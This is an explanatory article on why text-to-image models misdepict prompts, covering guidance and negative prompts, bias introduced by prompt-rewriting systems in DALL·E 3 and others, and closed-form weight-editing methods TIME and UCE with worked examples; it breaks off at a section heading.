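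Huberman and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday". The model associates howling wolves with the moon, so the first steps already produce a night scene. "Midday" is in the prompt throughout but cannot turn night into day in later steps. When the researchers started with a prompt for a dog and a bird and switched to the real prompt later, they got a wolf and a bat in daylight. The substitute has to have the right shape, though. Starting with a rat instead of a bird left nothing flying in the layout, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

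When the prompt switches also matters. To get a camping tent inside a bedroom, the researchers first prompted the model for a pillow fort. Using the full prompt from the first step failed in the usual way, and switching to it at step 14 of 50 changed only fine details. On the 100 difficult prompts, shifting the switches by up to one step made almost no difference, while shifting them by up to two steps lowered the average rating from 62 to 58. These experiments change only which prompt the model gets at each step, so they are causal evidence that the early steps matter. They tested only diffusion models, and autoregressive generators may behave differently.

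### What guidance and negative prompts can do

Many tools let users turn up the influence of the prompt. The usual technique is classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described in 2022. At each step the network estimates the noise in the half-finished image twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

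Here $z_t$ is the half-finished image at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt's embeddings and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt's embeddings. The network produces the two noise estimates $\epsilon$, and the program uses $\hat\epsilon$ to clean up the image. The guidance scale $s$ sets the strength of the guidance and is commonly 7.5. At $s=1$, the program uses only the estimate for the prompt.

Guidance amplifies whatever difference the prompt makes, whether or not it is the intended one. Suppose one number measured how strongly an estimate pushes a face toward wearing glasses. In this example, with invented numbers, the empty prompt gives 0.1 and "a man without glasses" gives 0.5, because the encoder has mishandled the negation. With a guidance scale of $s=7.5$, the result is $0.1+7.5\times(0.5-0.1)=3.1$, so stronger guidance makes the glasses more likely.

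A higher guidance scale therefore helps when a prompt pushes in the right direction too weakly. In tests by Teotia and colleagues, raising Flow-Int's guidance scale from 2 to 5 increased its Can-It score for explicit prompts from 0.261 to 0.309, but raising it further to 7.5 increased the score only to 0.315. Only the scale changed, so it caused the improvement, which leveled off quickly.

Abdel Magid and colleagues explain that a negative prompt replaces the empty one in the formula. If the negative prompt "glasses" gives 0.9, the result in the example becomes $0.9+7.5\times(0.5-0.9)=-2.1$, and the image moves away from glasses. This works better than writing "without glasses" because the encoder only has to represent the word "glasses", and the formula does the subtraction.

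In practice the subtraction is imprecise. *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* (2025) compared several ways to remove content that a model closely associates with the subject. Negative prompts came second but sometimes removed the content only partly. Li and colleagues found that negative prompts also often changed the image's structure and style. More specialized methods have similar drawbacks. In tests on four models, *Negation without Confusion* (2026) found that two existing methods made the models better at leaving things out but often reduced image quality. Some fast generators, including SDXL Turbo, normally run without guidance, so they make no second estimate for a negative prompt to replace.

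Neither technique can add knowledge, because both estimates come from the same network with the same weights. If a word has no effect on the estimate, the difference is zero, and multiplying it by 7.5 still gives zero. If the model has learned the subject only roughly, guidance amplifies that rough version. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often drew distorted rackets and shuttlecocks for "badminton" even at a scale of 7.5. A negative prompt such as "distorted" might push the image away from some of the errors, but it contains no information about what a shuttlecock looks like.

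### Which failures have faded?

Newer models have largely overcome some of these problems. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 to 30 difficult prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure, and people judged the images. The table shows the percentage of correct images for seven of these kinds. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) dates from 2023 and the other three models from 2024.

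| Type of request | SDXL | SD 3 Medium | SD 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors on the right objects | 40 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shapes on the right objects | 3 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Short text | 0 | 20 | 48 | 64 |
| Negation | 46 | 18 | 46 | 25 |
| Opposite of a normal relation | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Exact numbers of objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The improvement in color is far too large to be chance, even with only 30 prompts. It is consistent with the text-encoder explanation, since Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use T5 alongside CLIP. But their developers also changed the image networks and the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Results hardly improved for prompts that ask for the opposite of a normal relation, which resemble the conflicts that Huberman and colleagues study. The zeros for counting and long text come from testing models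 from 2024 or earlier on deliberately hard prompts, so they shouldn't be taken as limits for the latest commercial systems.

Chen and colleagues also found that SDXL Turbo failed on 12% of the 758 things by themselves, compared with 21% for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. With one attribute added, the failure rates were 72% and 84%. They tested newer models only on selected examples. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often made a "pink" tomato red, although it could make a purple one. FLUX.1-dev had trouble with gray cameras but not with cameras in other colors, so a general inability to attach colors to objects can't explain either model's failures.

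Negation shows no clear trend in the table. The difference between 46% and 25% is 13 successes against seven on 28 prompts, which could be chance. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a much larger scale. When the prompt stated that there was no ambulance on a rural highway, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all drew one. In a sample of images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, human reviewers saw the unwanted thing in 87% of the pictures that should have left it out.

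Software scored the closed models on a scale where 1 means that a thing always appears when the prompt requests it and never when the prompt excludes it. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while the three open models averaged 0.027. The software was much stricter than people, counting 0.5% of the cases in the human-checked sample as full successes, while people counted 6.2%. The gap between the models is therefore more informative than the scores, and it suggests that GPT-Image-1.5 handles negation better than the open models but still poorly.

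The open models also did better when the prompt used a word with the opposite meaning, such as "dirty", than when it used "no" or "not", as in "not clean". Asking for a dark street will probably work better than asking for a street with no lights.

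## What if the fault lies in the system that rewrites the prompt?

The failures described so far arise after the image model receives the prompt. But many commercial generators rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. If the rewriting introduces an error, the user may be unable to correct a depiction that the image model would have got right from the original prompt.

OpenAI built prompt revision into DALL·E 3 partly to prevent misrepresentation. The language model GPT-4 expanded short prompts into detailed descriptions, removed public figures and brand names, and varied people's skin tones. IBTimes UK described DALL·E 3 as ChatGPT's "former default image generator" in *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (2026), but other systems have similar rewriting programs. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026)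 used the ones that come with FLUX.2, HiDream-O1 and Ideogram 4.0.

### Asking for a realistic farm

The images of pig farms with free-roaming pigs come from a 2025 study of DALL·E 3, *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*. The researchers generated 4,800 images from 48 prompts, 100 for each. The prompts asked for dairy or pig farms and, for each type of farm, named either no country or one of three. They used three wordings: "A dairy farm", "A typical dairy farm", and a request for an image that "accurately represents the reality of what most dairy farms look like". Half of the prompts included an extra sentence meant to stop the system from rewriting them. GPT-4o classified the images as outdoor, indoor or unclear scenes, and one researcher then checked all of them and corrected 4.8% of the classifications.

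With prompt revision on, the basic dairy prompt produced cows on pasture in all 100 images, and asking for a typical farm did not change this. Even asking for reality produced outdoor scenes in 94% of the dairy images and 91% of the pig images. In the United States, fewer than 3% of lactating dairy cows have access to pasture, and 98–99% of pigs have no outdoor access.

The post *guest speaker sky sheng*, about a talk by the study's first author, quotes one example of how the language model rewrote the request for reality. The new prompt described Holstein cows on lush grass, a red barn with white trim, and workers "with diverse ethnic backgrounds" milking the cows. The model had followed the instruction to vary the people but ignored the request for realism.

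To stop the revision, the researchers used a sentence from OpenAI's documentation that included "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". DALL·E 3 returns the prompt it used, so they could check whether this worked. It did for nearly all the basic and typical prompts, and the pictures changed drastically. For the basic prompts, 60% of the dairy images and 96% of the pig images showed the animals indoors, with the pigs behind metal railings on concrete floors. For "typical" farms the figures were 56% and 82%, so the image model could clearly draw indoor farms.

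The sentence didn't stop DALL·E 3 from rewriting the requests for realism, though. It still rewrote them, only more simply, and 77% of the dairy images and 81% of the pig images remained outdoor scenes. We therefore don't know what the image model would have drawn from the user's own request. None of the 48 prompts mentioned a barn or a pen, either. Someone who knows what a modern dairy looks like could perhaps get a picture of one by describing it, so the study doesn't prove that no prompt can fix the misrepresentation. But people who ask what most farms look like often don't know, so they can't supply those details.

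Stopping the revision didn't always make the images more accurate. About 99% of New Zealand's dairy cows have access to pasture. With revision, at least 90% of the images for the basic New Zealand prompt showed this access, but without it only 29% did. The revision added pastoral details that the image model often left out by default, and these happened to be right for New Zealand.

### A koala behind the politician

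*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) covers revision across a much wider range of subjects. Its benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", spread over 14 areas of life from housing to policing. Each prompt has one English version that names no country and 31 versions that each name a place and use a language spoken there, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The researchers submitted them to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and collected the revised prompts and the images.

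They turned each revised prompt into an embedding and measured how much naming a place changed it. The measure is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings with and without the place, so 0 means they point in the same direction. The United States had the lowest average in every system, between 0.21 and 0.31, while Finland reached 0.47 in DALL·E 3. The fault lies in what the revisions added rather than in the size of the difference, since a living room in Finland may well differ from the default one.

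For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL·E 3's revised prompt put the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. Another revised prompt had a person doing sports in Egypt run past the pyramids. GPT-Image-1.5's revised prompt for a lawyer in Finland included snow-dusted buildings and a flag motif. In the Swiss and Nordic settings, 77–96% of the revised prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive added words, such as "snow" or "chalet", whatever their topic.

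Places with unusual revised prompts also tended to have unusual images, but the revisions may not have caused this. The image model might have drawn the koala anyway. To find out, Urman and colleagues gave SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 [dev] the original prompts for the United States, Britain, Australia and India, along with GPT-Image-1.5's revised versions. They ran both models with identical settings and no revision step. Another model described every picture, and the researchers counted the words in the descriptions. The table shows some results for FLUX.2.

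| Place | Word in the description | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | desert | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Australia | eucalyptus | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Britain | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| Britain | decker (as in double-decker bus) | 5.5% | 16.1% |
| India | kurta (a long shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |

This comparison supports a causal claim because each pair of pictures shares the same underlying request, image model and settings. Only the text differs, so a consistent difference between the pictures must come from the text. The image model's own biases affect both pictures, so they can't explain that difference. Those biases still appear in the pictures made from the original prompts, where both models drew Indian scenes with markers such as bindis and dhotis. The revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

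The word counts are more reliable evidence than the study's summary score for how narrow the vocabulary is. That score is the average of two shares, so it shouldn't exceed 1, but the published values for FLUX.2's images go up to 1.29. The descriptions of FLUX.2's revised-prompt images were slightly longer, by a median of seven words, but that could hardly explain the rise in "desert" from zero to 14.3%.

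The experiment has a narrower scope than the benchmark. All the revised prompts came from one small language model, gpt-5.4-nano, which the researchers had selected for GPT-Image-1.5. A further test on Switzerland gave a similar result, with revision adding lederhosen and fondue. But nobody gave the original prompts directly to the image models inside the three commercial systems, so how those models behave without revision can only be inferred. Urman and colleagues deliberately set no standard for how often a British scene should contain a Union Jack, though two pictures in five seems a lot for everyday scenes.

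### Finding the part at fault

These two studies suggest a procedure for locating a fault, starting with the text that the image model received. OpenAI and Google return revised prompts to programmers, but their websites typically don't show them to ordinary users. xAI's system has returned an empty field in place of the revised prompt since about March 2026, according to Urman and colleagues, so outsiders can test only the system as a whole. If the revised prompt is available, a tester can check whether it contains the error or omits something the user asked for.

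The next step is to disable the revision or, where the system allows it, replace the language model that revises the prompt. The tester then has to check the returned prompt again. In *Human asymmetries in AI art*, a study of simple sketches, DALL·E 3 frequently changed the prompts even when they included the sentence OpenAI recommends for preventing changes.

Finally, the tester runs the original and revised prompts through one fixed image model with no revision step, using the same seeds and settings. The developer can use the product's own image model. An outsider usually has to substitute an open model, which shows how the revised wording changes that model's images but not how it would change the product's.

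| Original prompt | Revised prompt | Likely explanation and next step |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The revision introduces the fault, so correct its instructions |
| Wrong | Right | The revision makes up for the image model's default, so keep it |
| Wrong | Wrong | The image model is at fault, perhaps along with the revision, so try a plain, explicit prompt and then consider its weights |
| Right | Right | If the product still fails, suspect its own image model or another component |

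Smaller effects take more images to detect. For example, 20 unrevised prompts might give 12 indoor farms and 20 revised ones none. If the text made no difference, all 12 would land in the unrevised batch less than once in 40,000 tries. A difference like the one for "desert" is much harder to detect. With 20 images from each prompt, the revised batch might have three deserts and the unrevised batch none, but three deserts would all land in the revised batch by chance about one time in nine. Urman and colleagues could detect the difference because they had about 270 pairs for Australia.

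Developers who check the rewritten prompts first can avoid pointless changes to the image model's weights. If every rewritten prompt describes cows on lush grass, a developer could edit how the image model represents a dairy farm and still get pasture, because the model would be following its prompt correctly. An audit of the finished images cannot identify the rewriting as the cause. Lyu and colleagues tested six systems and found that all of them tended to show equality rather than hierarchy, such as parents and children drawing up house rules together. Several of the systems rewrote the prompts, so the pictures alone don't show whether the image models or the rewriting produced the pattern.

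### Rewriting prompts on purpose

Since rewriting a prompt can add a koala behind a politician, it can also specify that a surgeon is a woman. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral rewrite 41 prompts. Each model could turn one prompt into four different ones, so that a user who asked for a doctor would get four distinct doctors. Peinl gave the original and rewritten prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and a version of Stable Diffusion XL, which generated 2,460 images in total.

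For the job prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, rewriting raised the share of people who weren't white from 25% to between 47% and 57%, depending on the language model. The share of men fell only from 61% to between 51% and 56%, but this average understates the improvement because jobs with only men and jobs with only women partly cancel out. Before rewriting, the four pictures for each job showed no women for eight of the 14 jobs and no men for another four. After rewriting, the underrepresented gender was missing from seven jobs with Llama, two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude.

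The weaker results often came from vague rewriting. Llama and Mistral sometimes just added the word "diverse", which gives an image model little to draw when the picture contains one person. ChatGPT and Claude more often described visible features.

Rewriting can also add variety where it is historically wrong. Peinl included five prompts, such as "king of England" and "Viking", from the controversy over historical images from Google's Gemini. The language models handled most of them correctly. However, Mistral made three of its four English kings female and asked for a person of color, and ChatGPT asked for a female pope, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 turned into a Black pope. These two failures are 10% of the 20 combinations of prompt and language model. The test shows that a language model can often recognize a historical subject, but it is too small to show that mistakes are rare.

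Long, specific prompts caused more problems. The language models removed a soldier's gun and made changes that users would probably see as a failure to follow instructions. Peinl suggests telling the models to leave detailed prompts alone. In a larger experiment, researchers at UC Berkeley randomly assigned 1,891 participants to different image generators. Automatic rewriting reduced DALL·E 3's advantage over the older DALL·E 2 by nearly 58%, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

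Even a good rewrite works only if the image model can follow it. Given prompts from Claude and Llama for a ballet dancer with a prosthetic leg, FLUX.1-dev did fairly well, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the prosthetic leg but omitted the other leg, and Stable Diffusion XL drew two healthy legs. Rewriting the prompt can therefore correct a default misrepresentation, but for a prompt-resistant one it is only a search for wording that happens to work.

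### Revision or a weight edit?

A weight edit, which directly changes selected weights of the image model, can target the same defaults, but prompt revision is easier to undo. A developer can delete an instruction from the rewriting program and see the effect on the next request. A developer who has kept a copy of the old weights can also restore them easily, but nobody can recall an edited open model from the people who have downloaded it.

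Prompt revision is also easier to inspect than an edit to the model's weights, provided the company shows the revised prompt. A reader can see the word "female" or the koala in it. An edit to the weights doesn't appear in the prompt, so detecting it from outside requires comparing pictures from before and after the edit. Users of commercial websites often see neither kind of change.

Prompt revision affects only requests that pass through the rewriting program, so anyone who runs an open image model directly gets the uncorrected default. An edit to the model applies wherever the edited weights are used and adds no delay. In Peinl's setup, rewriting the prompt took about 20 seconds, while generating four images took 14. But revision can adapt to the whole request, treating "a doctor" differently from "a doctor in a medieval monastery", whereas an edit to what "doctor" depicts may affect both.

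## How does changing a few weights change what a word depicts?

If a model can draw blue roses on request, changing its cross-attention layers can make it draw them by default, without any new pictures. The change gives the word "roses" on its own the effect in those layers that it already has in "blue roses". Orgad and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing). Later that year, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) extended it to edit many words at once and protect others, a method known as UCE. Both methods are closed-form edits, in which a formula gives the new weights directly, without any training.

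### Copying the effect of a better prompt

TIME starts from a source prompt that leaves an attribute unspecified, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt that specifies it, such as "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder turns both into embeddings, and TIME pairs each source token with the same token in the destination prompt. "Blue" has no match in the source prompt, so TIME discards its embedding. The destination embedding of "roses" still carries some information about the color.

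Let $c_i$ be the embedding of a source token and $c_i^*$ the embedding of its partner in the destination prompt. In each cross-attention layer, TIME uses the old matrices to compute the key and value of each partner:

$$k_i^*=W_K c_i^*,\qquad v_i^*=W_V c_i^*$$

These are the targets. TIME then looks for a new key projection $W'_K$ that sends the source tokens to their targets while staying close to the old one. It does this by minimizing a loss with two parts:

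$$\sum_i \lVert W'_K c_i-k_i^*\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert W'_K-W_K\rVert^2$$

The first part measures how far the source tokens still are from their targets. The second adds up the squares of all the changes to the matrix and multiplies the total by $\lambda$, a positive number the editor chooses. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more the loss favors leaving the matrix alone over reaching the targets. The value projection has a loss of the same form.

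Because both parts are sums of squares, the loss has a single lowest point, and ordinary calculus finds it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_i (W'_K c_i-k_i^*)\,c_i^{\top}+\lambda(W'_K-W_K)=0$$

and collecting the terms with $W'_K$ on one side gives the solution:

$$W'_K=\Bigl(\lambda W_K+\sum_i k_i^*c_i^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The term $\lambda I$ guarantees that the inverse exists, but the calculation becomes numerically unstable when $\lambda$ is below 0.01. Each layer can be solved separately, and editing all of them in Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

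### An example with two numbers per word

An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a list of 768 numbers, but two are enough to show what the formula does in an invented example. Suppose the old matrix is the identity. The embedding of "roses" is $(1,0)$ on its own and $(0.8,0.6)$ in "blue roses". The embedding of "poppies", which should stay red, is $(0.6,0.8)$.

With $\lambda=0.1$, the formula gives

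$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0.6&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.82&0\\0.55&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends "roses" to about $(0.82,0.55)$, which is 91% of the way to the target. But it also moves "poppies", which appears in neither prompt, from $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(0.49,1.13)$. With $\lambda=1$, "poppies" moves less, to $(0.54,0.98)$, but "roses" only gets to $(0.9,0.3)$, halfway to the target.

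Rearranging the formula shows why. When the edit has a single source token $c$ with target $k^*$, the new matrix does the following to any embedding $x$:

$$W'x=Wx+\frac{c\cdot x}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2}\,(k^*-Wc)$$

The last bracket is the full change that the editor wants for "roses". Every other word receives a share of that change, and the share depends on the dot product $c\cdot x$, which measures how much the word's embedding overlaps with that of "roses". "Poppies" has an overlap of 0.6, so it always moves 60% as far as "roses" does. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks both movements by the same factor, so it cannot separate the two words. A word whose embedding is at right angles to that of "roses", such as "teapot" at $(0,1)$, doesn't move.

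Overlap between embeddings also makes the edit useful. The embedding of "roses" in "a vase of roses" overlaps heavily with the one in "a pack of roses", so the roses in the vase turn blue as well. An edit that carries over to related prompts therefore also tends to leak into neighboring subjects.

This example is simplified. A real edit has several source tokens, so the shares are no longer in a fixed proportion. The formula controls only the keys and values, and the image also depends on how the rest of the network uses them. If an edit moves "poppies" half as far as "roses", the poppies in the image might stay red, turn blue or come out purple, and the only way to find out is to generate images.

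### Efficacy, generality and specificity

Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 test edits to measure these effects on real prompts. A typical one changes "A dog" into "A green dog". It comes with five related prompts that should also change, such as "A puppy" and "A chihuahua", and five that should not, such as "A cat" and "A wolf". They applied each edit to a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 24 images per prompt, and used CLIP to classify each image, for example as closer to "a cat" or "a green cat".

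The test has three main scores, which Orgad and colleagues adopted from work on editing language models. Efficacy is the share of images generated from the source prompt that show the new attribute. Generality is the same share for the related prompts. Specificity is the share of images generated from the other prompts that still look as they should.

| | Unedited model | After TIME | Unedited model with ideal prompts |
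|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

The last column gives the results when the prompt itself asks for the green dog or the green puppy and leaves the cat unchanged. The edit comes fairly close to these results on its own prompt but is much weaker on related prompts. It also ruins about a quarter of the neighboring pictures that were previously right. That is a high rate, although the test is strict because it uses the subjects most likely to be affected.

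Two measures of general quality barely changed. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, went from 12.67 to 12.10 (lower is better). A score for how well images match their captions fell from 31.24 to 30.88. Both measures use 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, few of which would involve the edited subject or its neighbors, so they show that the model still works in general but are weak evidence about leakage.

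The percentages cover 104 of the 147 edits. Orgad and colleagues dropped the other 43 because the unedited model failed too often even when the prompt asked for the new attribute, which leaves TIME nothing to copy. The scores therefore apply to default misrepresentations, not to prompt-resistant ones. They are also imperfect because CLIP is weak at matching colors to objects and was limited to two possible answers.

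*Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) replicated the result, measuring an efficacy of 87.2% for TIME on the same 104 edits.

### Choosing λ

Orgad and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100,000 on eight further edits. In one illustration, an edit puts cows on a beach. At low values of $\lambda$, goats also appear on the beach, and at high values, paintings of cows no longer show a beach.

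| λ | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1,000 lowered generality by almost 11 points and raised specificity by less than three. This fits the two-number example, since $\lambda$ weakens the edit everywhere instead of protecting particular words. Eight edits are too few for exact figures, but the pattern is clear. The $\lambda$ values are much larger than in the example, presumably because real embeddings are much longer than one unit and each edit adds up many of them, so a $\lambda$ of 1 has little effect.

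The same tests also varied the number of prompt versions and the matrices edited. TIME adds three more versions of each prompt pair to the loss, beginning with "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of". Without them, generality at $\lambda=0.1$ was 60.2%. Editing only the value projections, not the keys, raised specificity to 69.4% but lowered generality to 59.8%. Orgad and colleagues chose both matrices, all four versions and $\lambda=0.1$, the combination with the best harmonic mean of generality and specificity. Someone who cares more about collateral damage could reasonably choose a combination with higher specificity.

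The best value of $\lambda$ also depends on the model. When He and colleagues applied TIME to the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the edits failed completely at $\lambda = 0.1$. They searched values up to 3,000 and found that 50 worked best.

### From blue roses to a mixture of CEOs

An edit to the color of roses succeeds if every rose turns blue. Pictures of CEOs are harder to correct because the aim is a mix of men and women. If TIME copied the full effect of "A female CEO" onto "A CEO", nearly every CEO would become a woman.

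Orgad and colleagues used $\lambda$ to avoid this. At a high enough value, "CEO" moves only partway from its old meaning to "female CEO", and the random noise then determines whether each image shows a woman or a man. The formula has no term for the share of women, so finding the right value requires generating images and counting. The researchers searched for a separate $\lambda$ for each of 35 professions until prompts like "A photo of a CEO" gave roughly equal numbers of women and men. The values ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks.

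They then tested five other prompts per profession, such as "A CEO laughing", and computed an imbalance score:

$$\Delta=\frac{|F-50|}{50}$$

Here $F$ is the percentage of images that show women. A score of 0 means equal numbers, and 1 means everyone has the same gender. The average score fell from 0.57 to 0.28. The share of women rose from 4% to 35% for CEOs and from 2% to 50% for farmers. But teachers went from 85% women to 35%, which overshoots the 50% target, and nurses barely changed, from 100% to 92%. A setting that balances one prompt evidently doesn't balance every prompt about the same job.

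Editing all the professions in one model worked much less well, lowering the average only to 0.48, partly because each edit shifted the gender balance of other professions. Combining 82 of the ordinary test edits had the same weakness. Efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity dropped to 47%, so more than half of the neighboring pictures came out wrong.

### Protecting words by name

TIME penalizes every change to the matrix equally, whichever words it affects. Gandikota and colleagues replaced that penalty with a preservation set, a list of concepts whose keys and values should stay the same. With $E$ as the set of concepts to edit and $P$ as the preservation set, UCE minimizes

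$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum is the same as in TIME. The second adds a penalty only when the new matrix changes what a listed concept produces. The solution follows from the same steps as before:

$$W=\Bigl(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

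When a concept has several tokens, UCE edits only the last one. It also handles keys and values with the same formula.

The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists together cover every direction of the embedding space. To ensure this, UCE adds one artificial vector along each of the space's axes to the preservation list. If that list contains only these vectors, scaled to give each a weight of $\lambda$, their outer products sum to $\lambda I$ and the formula becomes TIME's, so TIME is the special case of UCE that protects no particular word. Gandikota and colleagues show that MEMIT, a method for editing many facts in a language model at once, is another special case.

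In the two-number example, suppose the editor lists "poppies". The two embeddings already cover both directions, so the artificial vectors can be left out. UCE then gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.15\\0.6&0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

This sends "roses" exactly to $(0.8,0.6)$ and leaves "poppies" exactly at $(0.6,0.8)$, which TIME couldn't do with any $\lambda$. But the matrix now also moves "teapot", which nobody listed, from $(0,1)$ to $(0.15,0.55)$, whereas TIME would have left it in place. To keep "poppies" in place, UCE had to change how the matrix acts on another direction, and "teapot" lies in that direction.

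The obvious response is to list the teapot as well, but then there are three demands on a matrix that can satisfy only two. The formula has to compromise, and it misses all three:

| Word | Wanted | TIME, λ = 0.1 | UCE, "poppies" listed | UCE, "poppies" and "teapot" listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roses | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.82, 0.55) | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.84, 0.49) |
| poppies | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.49, 1.13) | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.54, 0.98) |
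| teapot | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.15, 0.55) | (0.05, 0.86) |

Embeddings with 768 numbers can satisfy far more constraints, but still a limited number. In one experiment, Gandikota and colleagues erased the styles of 100 artists from Stable Diffusion while preserving those of 900 others. These 1,000 constraints are more than 768 dimensions can satisfy exactly, unless some of them coincide.

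### Steering toward a chosen ratio

UCE also has a different way of producing a mixture of people. It doesn't copy the effect of a complete destination prompt such as "a female CEO". It starts from the profession's own embedding $c$ and adds adjustable amounts of the embeddings for separate attributes, such as "male" and "female":

$$v^*=W_{\text{old}}\,(c+\alpha_1a_1+\alpha_2a_2+\dots+\alpha_pa_p)$$

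Here $a_1$ to $a_p$ are the attribute embeddings and $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_p$ are the amounts. The sum can have any number of terms, so one edit can target a mixture of several ethnic groups, while a pair of prompts in TIME offers only two alternatives.

No formula gives the right amounts, so UCE finds them in a loop:

1. Generate sample images for each profession and let CLIP count how many show each attribute.
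2. If every share is within five percentage points of its target, move the profession from the edit list to the preservation set.
3. For the remaining professions, adjust each $\alpha$ in proportion to the gap between the current share and the target.
4. Compute new weights with the UCE formula and start again, until the edit list is empty.

Suppose women appear in 6% of the images of CEOs and the target is 50%. With a step size of 1, the first round adds 0.44 times the embedding of "female" and subtracts 0.44 times that of "male". (The published pseudocode reverses the subtraction, which would make the imbalance worse unless the step size is negative.) If women appear in 40% of the next batch, the multiplier drops to 0.10.

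Moving finished professions to the preservation set avoids generating more test images for them. It also protects them from later edits, which was the main difficulty when TIME edited several professions together.

### Did UCE reduce the imbalance?

Gandikota and colleagues edited 35 professions in Stable Diffusion, generated 250 images for each, and used the same imbalance score. They also tested TIME with and without their preservation term.

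| Method | Average imbalance | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.67 | 84 to 16 |
| TIME | 0.44 | 72 to 28 |
| TIME with a preservation set | 0.31 | 66 to 34 |
| UCE | 0.22 | 61 to 39 |

Adding a preservation set to TIME (third row) closed more than half of the gap between TIME and UCE. The rest of the improvement presumably came from the loop and the new kind of target. Sampling error accounts for a small part of the remaining imbalance, since even a perfectly balanced profession would score about 0.05 on average with 250 images.

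The 0.44 for TIME is more fairly compared with the 0.48 its developers reported for editing all the professions together than with the 0.28 they got by tuning each profession separately. UCE's advantage is therefore largest when a developer wants to correct many professions in one model. For a single profession, it is unclear from the published averages which method is better, because the two papers used different prompts and started from different levels of imbalance.

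Results for individual professions also varied considerably around the averages. In the full table of 36 professions, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.06 for construction workers and from 0.92 to 0.06 for carpenters, but only from 0.90 to 0.51 for developers. Three professions that had been close to balanced became less so, with the largest increase for counselors, from 0.06 to 0.40. The loop should stop only when a profession is within five percentage points of an equal split, which means a score of 0.10 or below, yet only ten of the 36 ended in that range. Perhaps the loop sampled too few images to estimate the shares reliably, or later rounds altered professions that were already finished.

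CLIP both steered the loop and scored the final images. If it consistently misclassified some people, for example by labeling women with short hair as men, the loop would build that error into the model and the score wouldn't reveal it. Gandikota and colleagues judged automatic classification of ethnicity too unreliable for measurement. They present example pictures that look more varied, but no numbers for ethnicity.

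The same formula can also remove concepts. UCE erases an artist's style by mapping the artist's name to a general word such as "art", and moderates nudity by mapping "nudity" to the empty prompt. A model given all three kinds of edit at once had an average gender imbalance of 0.27, only slightly worse than with the profession edits alone.

### What later methods kept and replaced

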